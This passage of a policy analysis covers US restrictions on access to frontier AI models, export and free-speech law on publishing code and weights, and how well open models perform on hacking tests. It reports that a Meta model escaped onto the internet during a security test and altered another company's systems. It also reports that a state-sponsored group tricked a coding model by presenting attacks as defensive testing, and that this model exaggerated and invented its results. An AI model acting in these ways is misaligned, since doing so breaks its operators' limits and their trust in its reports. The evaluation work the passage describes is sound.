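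French President Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight, and Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly gave other G7 leaders a similar warning. Some European lawmakers called the US power to cut off access a "kill switch". But according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, European leaders did not discuss the order when they met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected the official programme of the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July to barely mention the subject.

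### The rules since June

Allies have learned little since then about how Washington will decide the next case. In August the White House finished the testing framework that the June order required, but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework relies on voluntary cooperation before release and expressly does not restrict open models afterward. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said that outsiders could not tell whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the June controls turned the framework into a licensing system that is voluntary only in name, because every developer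 has seen what may happen to one that falls out with the government.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord on safety controls and audits, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as light regulation. The latest step came on 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These terms cover how companies supervise their models and do not address which allies may use them.

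Allies without access also have less evidence about the models from the United States than before. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the American government's testing centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### The damage to American credibility

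The administration had wanted the world to adopt American AI. It had a programme for exporting the "full AI technology stack", meaning chips, models and everything between, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*. Dean Ball, who used to advise the administration on AI, told Axios that officials' willingness to cut off all foreign use of the best models showed they no longer considered the strategy behind this programme relevant (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

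Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon strategist now at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the fullest case that the ban damaged American security as well as trade. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, he argues that a defender-first window is worth having only if as many defenders as possible use it, even if some malicious users also gain access. He cites estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind America's. American infrastructure companies lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, which would be 6% to 15% of that lead. Foreign partners lost more, and Ferren thinks this harms the United States directly because American bases in countries such as Japan depend on local power, water and communications.

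He also blames Anthropic. The day before the ban, the company apologised for secretly limiting Fable's answers to users it suspected of trying to copy its technology. An ally that depends on a hosted model is exposed to such decisions by the developer as well as by the government.

RUSI's commentator, Louise Marie Hurel, is more concerned with who decides. She accepts that some tiers of access make sense, but objects that officials set them by a classified threshold and a private list of partners. The EU also claims the power to inspect general-purpose models, but under a published law. She expects three consequences:

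- Rules will fragment, as each company and government invents its own tiers.
- Excluded countries will turn to their own models or to open-weight ones, many of them Chinese.
- Governments will be able to capture companies, because each must bargain alone, and a company that has just displeased Washington is in no position to refuse.

She proposes a common vocabulary for levels of access, with published criteria for what triggers a review and what makes a partner trusted. She borrows principles from computer security, such as giving each user only the access a task needs, and only until the task is done. She admits that standards bodies work slowly, so she would begin with minimum rules on disclosure. Published criteria would have helped in June, when even Anthropic didn't know exactly what it was supposed to fix, but a president could still ignore them.

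Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that unpredictable American controls make it harder to agree on global safeguards, which can't work without the United States and its companies.

The evidence of lost trust is mostly speeches and plans. The EU responded to the ban by asking for more access to Mythos and joining Pax Silica, neither of which suggests a break with American technology. But distrust may take years to show its full effect. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares AI to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and then kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

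### What a dependent country can do

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, don't think most countries can build their own frontier model the way Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion, and a single leading model in late 2027 is projected to cost $1–3 billion. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Importing the chips would also leave a country dependent on foreign suppliers.

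They recommend several layers of protection instead. A dependent government should first negotiate guarantees of access, as it might for energy or weapons. These would include published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and compensation or another remedy if the supplier's government breaks the terms. Allies have leverage because the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that make advanced chips. Organisations that depend on AI should use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries. In practice that means one American and one Chinese supplier, though Beijing could also withhold its companies' models.

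The next layer is local inference, which means running models on domestic computers under national control. Woodward and Rogoyski put its cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. These computers would run open-weight models as a hedge, and the government should store the weights itself, because a download site can close as easily as a hosted service. It also needs enough chips. Moonshot, which developed the open-weight Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 accelerators to run it. The weights would just fit in the memory of 18 H100s, but a working service needs more than room for the weights. Smaller countries could share the cost by pooling their computing centres.

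| Protection | Probable effect in June 2026 | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee from Washington | Warning, or an exemption for allied defenders | A future president may break it |
| Two American suppliers | Most work moves to the other supplier | One government can restrict both |
| Stored open weights and local chips | Work continues with a weaker model | Too few chips or trained staff |
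| Pooled regional computing | Small states get the same fallback | Partners disagree over who goes first in a crisis |

In June, a guarantee would have helped most, because the government seems to have acted in haste rather than out of hostility to allies. Consulting them might have produced a list of exempt partners on the first day. Stored weights offer better protection against a deliberate cut-off, but they would not fully replace Mythos. British and American government testers found in July that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading closed models at developing exploits.

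Much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and deciding which repairs are urgent, doesn't need a frontier model. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as default passwords and outdated software. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a poor country would almost certainly get more protection from fixing these than from training a model. Their paper is a draft published without peer review, and they acknowledge that they generalise from a single episode lasting less than three weeks. But they argue that governments tend to reuse a power after showing that it works.

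A presidential memorandum of 5 June similarly directs the US government's own national-security agencies to use diverse suppliers and keep operational control of the systems they rely on.

### The case for national control

The American government had good reasons to control Mythos 5 more tightly than ordinary software. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Stanciuc reports that in a government test, Mythos found flaws in classified American systems within hours. CIA director John Ratcliffe has compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The comparison is only partly apt, since the same model can help repair the flaws it finds. But repairs take time, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

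As with shared weights, every additional partner also increases the risk of a leak, though here the owner can at least close a stolen account. Ferren says the White House reportedly changed course partly because unauthorised people had got into restricted models.

National control is also more practical for hosted models than for software that people can copy. According to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026), American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s after the software had spread around the world.

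Allies gain something even from a programme that excludes them. If Apple and Microsoft use Mythos to repair their products, customers in every country can install the repairs. But the repairs don't cover software that only one country uses, such as the control system of its electricity grid or the code behind its tax service, which that country's defenders need to test themselves.

These arguments support control over who uses the model, but nationality is a poor way to decide who gets access. The order of 12 June excluded staff of the British institute that had helped to test Fable's safeguards, while leaving any American legally free to use the model. It would also have been hard to enforce against spies, who can lie about their nationality or use somebody else's account. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group had already used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations,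 after tricking the model by falsely presenting the work as defensive testing.

A list of vetted organisations addresses the danger better than cutting off all foreign access. By 26 June the Commerce Department had accepted that foreigners working for a trusted partner could use Mythos 5, and it could have admitted allied cyber-defence agencies on the same reasoning. The department could still have removed any of them later, so those agencies would have needed a fallback in case they lost access.

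## Can a government legally stop or order the publication of AI code?

The letter that shut off Mythos and Fable in June 2026 concerned models running on Anthropic's own computers. The US government has much less legal authority to stop a company from posting code or weights for anyone to download. Its export rules mostly control what people send to particular foreigners, not what they publish, and the Constitution limits how far officials could extend them to publication.

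### What American export rules cover

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), govern most civilian goods, software and technology, including those with military uses. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as any transmission of an item out of the country, so emailing a file abroad counts. Showing source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts permanent residents of the United States.

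A foreigner who learns controlled technology by inspecting or discussing it has received a deemed export, even if nobody copies anything. An allied inspector who read controlled training code in a locked room would therefore receive an export, and so would the Chinese auditors whom Plan A would admit to American research sites. The government would have to license the auditors' visits or change the rules.

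Many exports need no licence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, and anything under its authority that isn't on the list is classed as EAR99. Companies can send EAR99 items to most allied recipients without a licence. Ordinary training code probably belongs in this class.

Published material is almost entirely outside the rules. Under *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), unclassified software or technology counts as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. Older official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) added that nobody needs a licence to make technology public for the first time. A company might therefore need a licence to send a controlled file to one laboratory in Paris, but not to post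 it on a public website, where laboratories in Beijing and Moscow could also download it.

BIS makes two exceptions to its exclusion for published material. Published encryption software stays under the export rules unless it meets extra conditions. Under a clause added in 2020, so do files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. BIS could try to write a similar clause for model weights, which a machine also runs directly, and Congress has exempted it from the usual duty to take public comments before changing export rules. The exclusion is therefore a policy that officials can narrow, if the courts let them.

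Hosted access fits these rules badly because customers never see the code or weights. The government might reply that customers can distil the model by training another one on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Skilled people can do this laboriously, yet the rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, that a single answer might count as technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. That would justify controls on dangerous answers, but hardly on a whole model.

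### Software made for weapons

The State Department runs a separate and stricter system for arms. Its rules cover "technical data", which under eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* includes classified information about weapons and any software directly related to them. A general-purpose model doesn't clearly count as such software just because an army uses it, but code that connects the model to a missile's sensors probably would.

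These rules also exclude information in the public domain, but they define it more narrowly. A general release to the public counts only after the responsible government department has approved it, according to the definition CustomsMobile reproduces. A company can therefore take civilian code out of the export rules by posting it online, but not a missile's guidance software.

Classification is stricter still, but under the executive order that has governed it since 2009, officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. They can't classify a company's privately developed training method just because it is dangerous. Congress has let the government impose secrecy on some private work, such as nuclear weapons designs and inventions in patent applications, but the patent rule doesn't cover methods that an AI company keeps as trade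 secrets, because the company never files an application for them.

If an American company writes training code with its own money and emails it to a British government laboratory, that is an export under the EAR. If the code is EAR99, the company probably needs no licence, although BIS could require one by sending an is-informed letter. If the company instead posts the code on a public website, the code counts as published and the company needs no approval.

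Now suppose the Pentagon hires the company to adapt the code for a classified targeting system. The company cannot legally publish the adapted version. To share it with Britain, the company must apply to the State Department with full details of the transaction. The British recipient, the end user and a British government representative must all sign a certificate on use and onward transfer, according to the eCFR. The Pentagon could also sell the system to Britain directly, under the law on foreign military sales. In either case, the version the company has already posted stays public.

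### Code as protected speech

The main American precedents on publishing code come from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department, which then treated encryption as a munition, told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995 and won in the trial court.

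In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, so the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts rarely allow these. Under the scheme, officials could refuse a licence on vague national-security grounds, had no firm deadline for a final decision, and didn't have to defend it in court.

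In September 1999, less than five months after the panel issued its opinion, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the case ended without another ruling from the appeals court. Lawyers still use the panel's reasoning, but no court has to follow it.

*Junger v. Daley* has more legal force. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing the code but would need a licence for the electronic version. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because people use it to exchange information and ideas about programming. But the judges also said that code performs functions, which the government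 may regulate. Any such regulation must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restrict no more speech than that interest requires. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules passed this test.

The Third Circuit made these claims harder to win in February 2026. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed people computer code for 3D-printing guns, and Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, challenged the law. Krause (2026) wrote in the court's opinion, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, that the case "treads fresh ground" on constitutional protection for code. The judges accepted that code can be speech but ruled that the company hadn't given enough facts to show that its own files were expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation*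 (2026). The court refused to reconsider in April, according to Knapp's *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (2026). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something is protected automatically or only with further signs of expressiveness.

### Does the reasoning extend to weights?

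Bernstein and Junger won their main point because programmers read source code, whereas nobody reads weights. Critics of the encryption rules once got round them by printing the source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, as a book and scanning it abroad. Printing the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 at 5,000 numbers to the page would take 560 million pages, and reading them would teach a person almost nothing. Even the *Bernstein* panel said that much software isn't expressive. If other courts adopt the Third Circuit's approach, a developer would have to show what its weights express and to whom.

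There is a reasonable case that model weights are speech. Scientists publish weights so that others can check their results, and they study the weights to learn how models work. The Supreme Court has treated creating and sharing information as speech, even when the information is not an argument or a story. A court could accept all this and still allow a restriction aimed at what the weights do when someone runs them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections anyway. The faults that the *Bernstein* panel found suggest that these protections would be clear criteria, short deadlines and a quick hearing before a judge. Officials never published the June letter to Anthropic, and it had none of these protections.

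The First Amendment protects research papers and readable training code much more strongly than weights. This is a problem for the MIRI draft treaty, which would ban some research on algorithms, because the Supreme Court said in 1957 that a treaty can't override constitutional rights. Plan A would mainly restrict weights, which have the least protection. But to stop a dangerous algorithm from spreading, the American government would have to restrict the kind of publication that courts protect most.

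The government might still win such a case if the danger were severe enough. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The case shows that a court can forbid the publication of technical ideas, but that doing so helps little once somebody else has the same ideas.

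### Policy on weights from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, published the government's main study of open weights. The study found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access only if the evidence justified doing so. The government would assess marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing tools.

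In January 2025 the Biden administration placed the first American export control on model weights themselves. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a hundred times the ceiling in the MIRI draft, and counted later fine-tuning toward that total. It also applied to weights that anyone trained abroad on advanced chips under American control. The rule didn't necessarily cover a model's architecture or other code.

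The rule exempted published weights, which Reddie attributes to the difficulty of containing weights after publication. But the exemption perversely let a developer escape the control on its most dangerous model by publishing the weights. The exemption also depended on the model's licence, since a licence that limits redistribution may not meet the definition of "published". Llama's eligibility might therefore have been less certain under Meta's restrictive licence than under a fully open one.

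The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Harvard Law Review's essay treats the control as gone, but it was still in BIS's published regulations on 7 April 2026. The control therefore seems not to have been formally repealed, so reviving it would be quicker than writing a new rule. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, opposed export controls on open-weight models and said America should offer the best ones for others to build on, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

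By the summer of 2026 some officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. They accused Chinese developers of distilling American models (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Nvidia and a new trade group for smaller technology companies campaigned against the idea. SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia, IBM, Mozilla, Microsoft and Meta also signed an open letter against further restrictions on open-weight models.

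On 4 August 2026, White House officials described their new review framework to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported from people familiar with the meeting that the framework exempted open-weight models for the time being, but that officials were considering adding them. Since the framework is voluntary, the exemption only means that open-weight developers aren't asked to take part. It is not a decision that open weights are safe or that companies have a right to publish them. Outsiders can't check how the exemption works or when it might end, because the framework's text is secret.

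### Should open-weight models be exempt from review?

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exemption in the Washington Examiner article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argues that the developer of a closed model controls the model and everything around it, so a test before release examines what customers will get. People who download an open model soon fine-tune it and connect it to other tools, so a test of the original may be out of date within days while still appearing to carry the government's approval. He fears that compulsory tests would favour large companies and slow American open models to China's benefit. He would rather test working systems that have passwords, network access and the power to run code than test publicly available files.

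Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, answers that publishing a model's weights doesn't make it less dangerous. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in reviewing 1.1 but exempting 1.2 because outsiders will be able to download it.

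MacCarthy is less convincing on safeguards. He accepts that users can strip them from an open model, sometimes within minutes, but replies that fine-tuning and distillation can defeat a closed model's safeguards too. However, only a closed model's developer can watch for such attempts and stop them. This is a reason to test open models with their safeguards already removed, to measure what a hostile user could get out of them. Later fine-tuning might add abilities that the test missed, but the result would still be useful because the weeks before release are the last chance to keep an open model from spreading. MacCarthy has the better argument on this point, though an advisory review wouldn't stop a developer who ignored it.

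### What a ban would have to reach

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they are applied at the right points. The most obvious point is before the developer releases the model. BIS could require a licence while the weights are still private, but it would have to deal with its own exclusion for publication and then with the First Amendment. Just Security points out that a licence would force developers to check who their users are, which is incompatible with letting anyone download a model.

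A government could try to restrict a released model through the companies that store and run it. MacCarthy notes that most people get weights from a platform like Hugging Face and run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He admits that a ban wouldn't eliminate dangerous models, but thinks driving them underground would keep ordinary users away, as bans on guns and stolen credit cards do. His opponents reply that copies spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would mainly stop law-abiding Americans.

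How well such a ban worked would depend on the model's size. Most people who want to run a model as large as Kimi K3 have to rent chips from a company that can refuse. A model small enough for a desktop computer needs no cloud provider, so a ban on it would have to rely on download sites and the threat of prosecution. Foreign governments and criminal groups with their own chips could evade a ban on either.

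In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban would look like, whether it could be implemented, and how it would affect digital sovereignty. The hardest part may be defining what is banned. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company that runs one on its own servers, a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A ban on only the original file would be easy to evade, because a little fine-tuning changes a copy's digital fingerprint. Extending the ban to all derivatives would require a way to tell whether one model was derived from another, and would also affect companies that had altered a model to make it safer.

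Export law is also a poor fit for a ban on domestic use, since an American who runs a Chinese model in the United States exports nothing. A 2019 executive order on technology from foreign adversaries fits better because it was written with imports in mind. But the order relies on an emergency-powers statute, and an amendment to that statute protects "informational materials" from regulation. A litigant has already argued that Fable and its answers are such materials, and a developer of published weights could make the same claim.

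The supplier's government could also stop the release of models abroad. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, describes a surprise Chinese proposal for new export controls, which raised fears that Beijing might cut off the open models that foreign companies depend on. She thinks Beijing isn't doing so yet but is making clear that it can. If it did, foreign users would lose access to future models but keep the ones they already have.

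### Can a government order a release?

No American law plainly lets a president order a company to publish its source code or weights. The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' and demand information about industry, which might get a model to the Pentagon, but it has no provision for releasing the model to the public. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, and a president who seized a company's weights without such authority would probably face the same objection.

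Congress could pass a law ordering publication, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and trade secrets can be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law that let officials disclose the safety data companies submitted to get pesticides approved. The Court held that Monsanto might have a claim to compensation for data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted later, when it knew the data could be disclosed and chose to seek approval anyway. A law requiring Plan A's kind of publication would therefore be easier to defend if it covered future research at licensed data centres than if it ordered companies to publish secrets they already held.

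Companies would also object on free-speech grounds. If source code is speech, an order to publish it compels speech, which the First Amendment also limits. Courts often let governments require factual disclosures about a product, such as its ingredients and risks, but requiring a company to publish all of its source code is a much larger demand.

Governments have more freedom with code they paid for. An American agency that funds software entirely usually gets broad rights to use and share it, unless the contract or secrecy rules restrict them. An ally or legislature that wants a system opened later should therefore settle the rights before anyone writes the code, as the long dispute over the F-35 showed.

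### The European exemption

The EU regulates open models mainly by placing duties on their developers. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the models. It waives both duties for a model released under a free and open-source licence if the developer publishes the weights and information about the architecture and use. The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model, so one with restrictions like Llama's may not qualify. Open developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

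The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, would fall below that threshold. A developer that openly releases a model that poses systemic risk has to assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack, just as a closed developer does. The EU exemption therefore reduces paperwork only for smaller open models, whereas the American exemption matters most for models powerful enough to be reviewed.

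The Act also gives the European Commission powers that American officials lack. When the Commission evaluates a general-purpose model, it may ask for access to the source code, and it can fine a developer that refuses. It may also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the European market. Because the Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, the Commission can compel a developer to let it inspect the code but not to publish it.

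## What does an adversary gain from an open release?

American law lets most developers publish their models' weights, so it matters what hostile users could do with them. An adversary can gain a usable capability, such as a model that writes attack code, or knowledge that speeds up its own AI development. It can also learn the weaknesses of a system that the owner still relies on. A criminal group mostly wants something it can run. A state with its own frontier laboratory may already have a model nearly as good, and might learn more from its enemy's targeting software than from another chatbot.

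### What Kimi K3 could do for an attacker

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3. Moonshot had just launched the model as a hosted service and later published its weights under what TechInformed describes as a custom licence. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of two tests.

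ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model earns credit for every stage it reaches on each flaw, from crashing the software to full code execution, which lets the attacker run any program. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 didn't reach full code execution on any of the flaws, while the leading closed models reached it on an average of 20.

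The other test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Four closed models had completed it before, the strongest in six or seven attempts out of ten. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once somebody gets it inside.

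Most real networks would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through it that its builders had planted. Ten attempts is also a small sample, since one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. Even a 10% rate would be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, because ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert somebody.

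The testers measured the closed models' full ability by switching off their safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The difference between what a hostile user can get from open and closed models is therefore smaller than it appears from the scores.

Newer open models have gone further. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the repaired version.

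In one test, two open models matched or beat all five closed models at finding website flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes the experiment, in which A Security, an Israeli company, planted 14 flaws in each of several specially built websites. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%. The test included closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, but none from Anthropic. Every model worked inside A Security's four-agent harness, which may have narrowed the differences between them. The result suggests that an attacker with a good harness doesn't need the best model to find flaws in ordinary websites.

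Hackers already use open models. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). This is better evidence of misuse than any simulation, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without the model.

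### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the most detailed published comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded novice to those suited to an expert with ten years' experience, and then looked for the closed model that each open model matched. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI estimates that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

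Other researchers have measured different models and abilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with AISI that the model's hacking skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, but puts its overall ability level with the older GPT-5.2. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability, and published a separate estimate for hacking in October, summarised in its *Open-weight models*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study in which Lyptus Research measured how long human security experts would take to do the tasks that models can complete. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) summarises another CAISI evaluation. The newest figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026),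 which counts the days that open models took to reach scores the closed frontier had already achieved.

| Estimate | Open models and abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| The Decoder | Open models in general, hacking | 5.7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall ability | 6 months |
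| Signal and Syntax | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several fields including hacking | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026, overall ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall scores | 93 days |

An adversary interested in hacking should expect a longer lag than the general figures suggest. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities before releasing it. Its 93-day lag is therefore a poor measure of its value to a hacker.

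A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability between the two models. In December Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported on a harder simulated network, with no planted attack route. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which is only a few months older, failed every time. The safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

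GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If the lag stays between four and seven months, open models will match it between January and April 2027. AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps in ability that closed models made from April 2026. The lag determines how long defenders have to prepare.

### Nonproliferation, and what limits the people who download a model

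Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for keeping powerful weights out of general circulation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare advanced AI to the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They say governments should track the most powerful chips as they do enriched uranium, protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, and require safeguards on the models people use. These measures are aimed mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors, who might use AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. They expect rival states to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks a monopoly on superintelligence. They think the United States and China can still cooperate on nonproliferation, because neither wants terrorists to have such weapons.

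Publishing a model's weights would defeat most of this programme for that model. Its developer couldn't keep the weights from terrorists, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. For example, they can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. AISI found that the safeguards of recent open models barely hindered its testers.

Opponents of strict controls reply that a download is of little use to someone without chips and expertise. Tse and colleagues make this argument about the largest models. Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, far more than an ordinary user owns. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that describes the model as open but not runnable by most people who have it. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index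 Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. People with ordinary equipment are therefore further behind the frontier than the estimates of four to seven months imply.

An attacker can, however, rent computing power. AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But the hosting company might notice and refuse, so a group that wants to run a large model in complete secrecy still has to buy the chips.

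Lack of skill still limits attackers, although less than it did. In the Chinese campaign of 2025 that used Anthropic's coding tool, the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. It also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, so its operators had to check them. The campaign breached only a few of its roughly thirty targets. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect. Later models need less help. The Astra models worked out their own attack on AISI's harder network when testers gave them only the objective.

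The nuclear comparison fits chips better than weights, because chips, like uranium, are physical objects that inspectors can count, while weights are files that anyone can copy. A government also can't stop proliferation by restricting its own companies if a foreign model is a good substitute. Still, the limits on chips and skill are a reason to delay a dangerous release rather than ignore the danger. As equipment gets cheaper and models need less guidance, more of the people who downloaded the weights will be able to use them.

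### Marginal risk and OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

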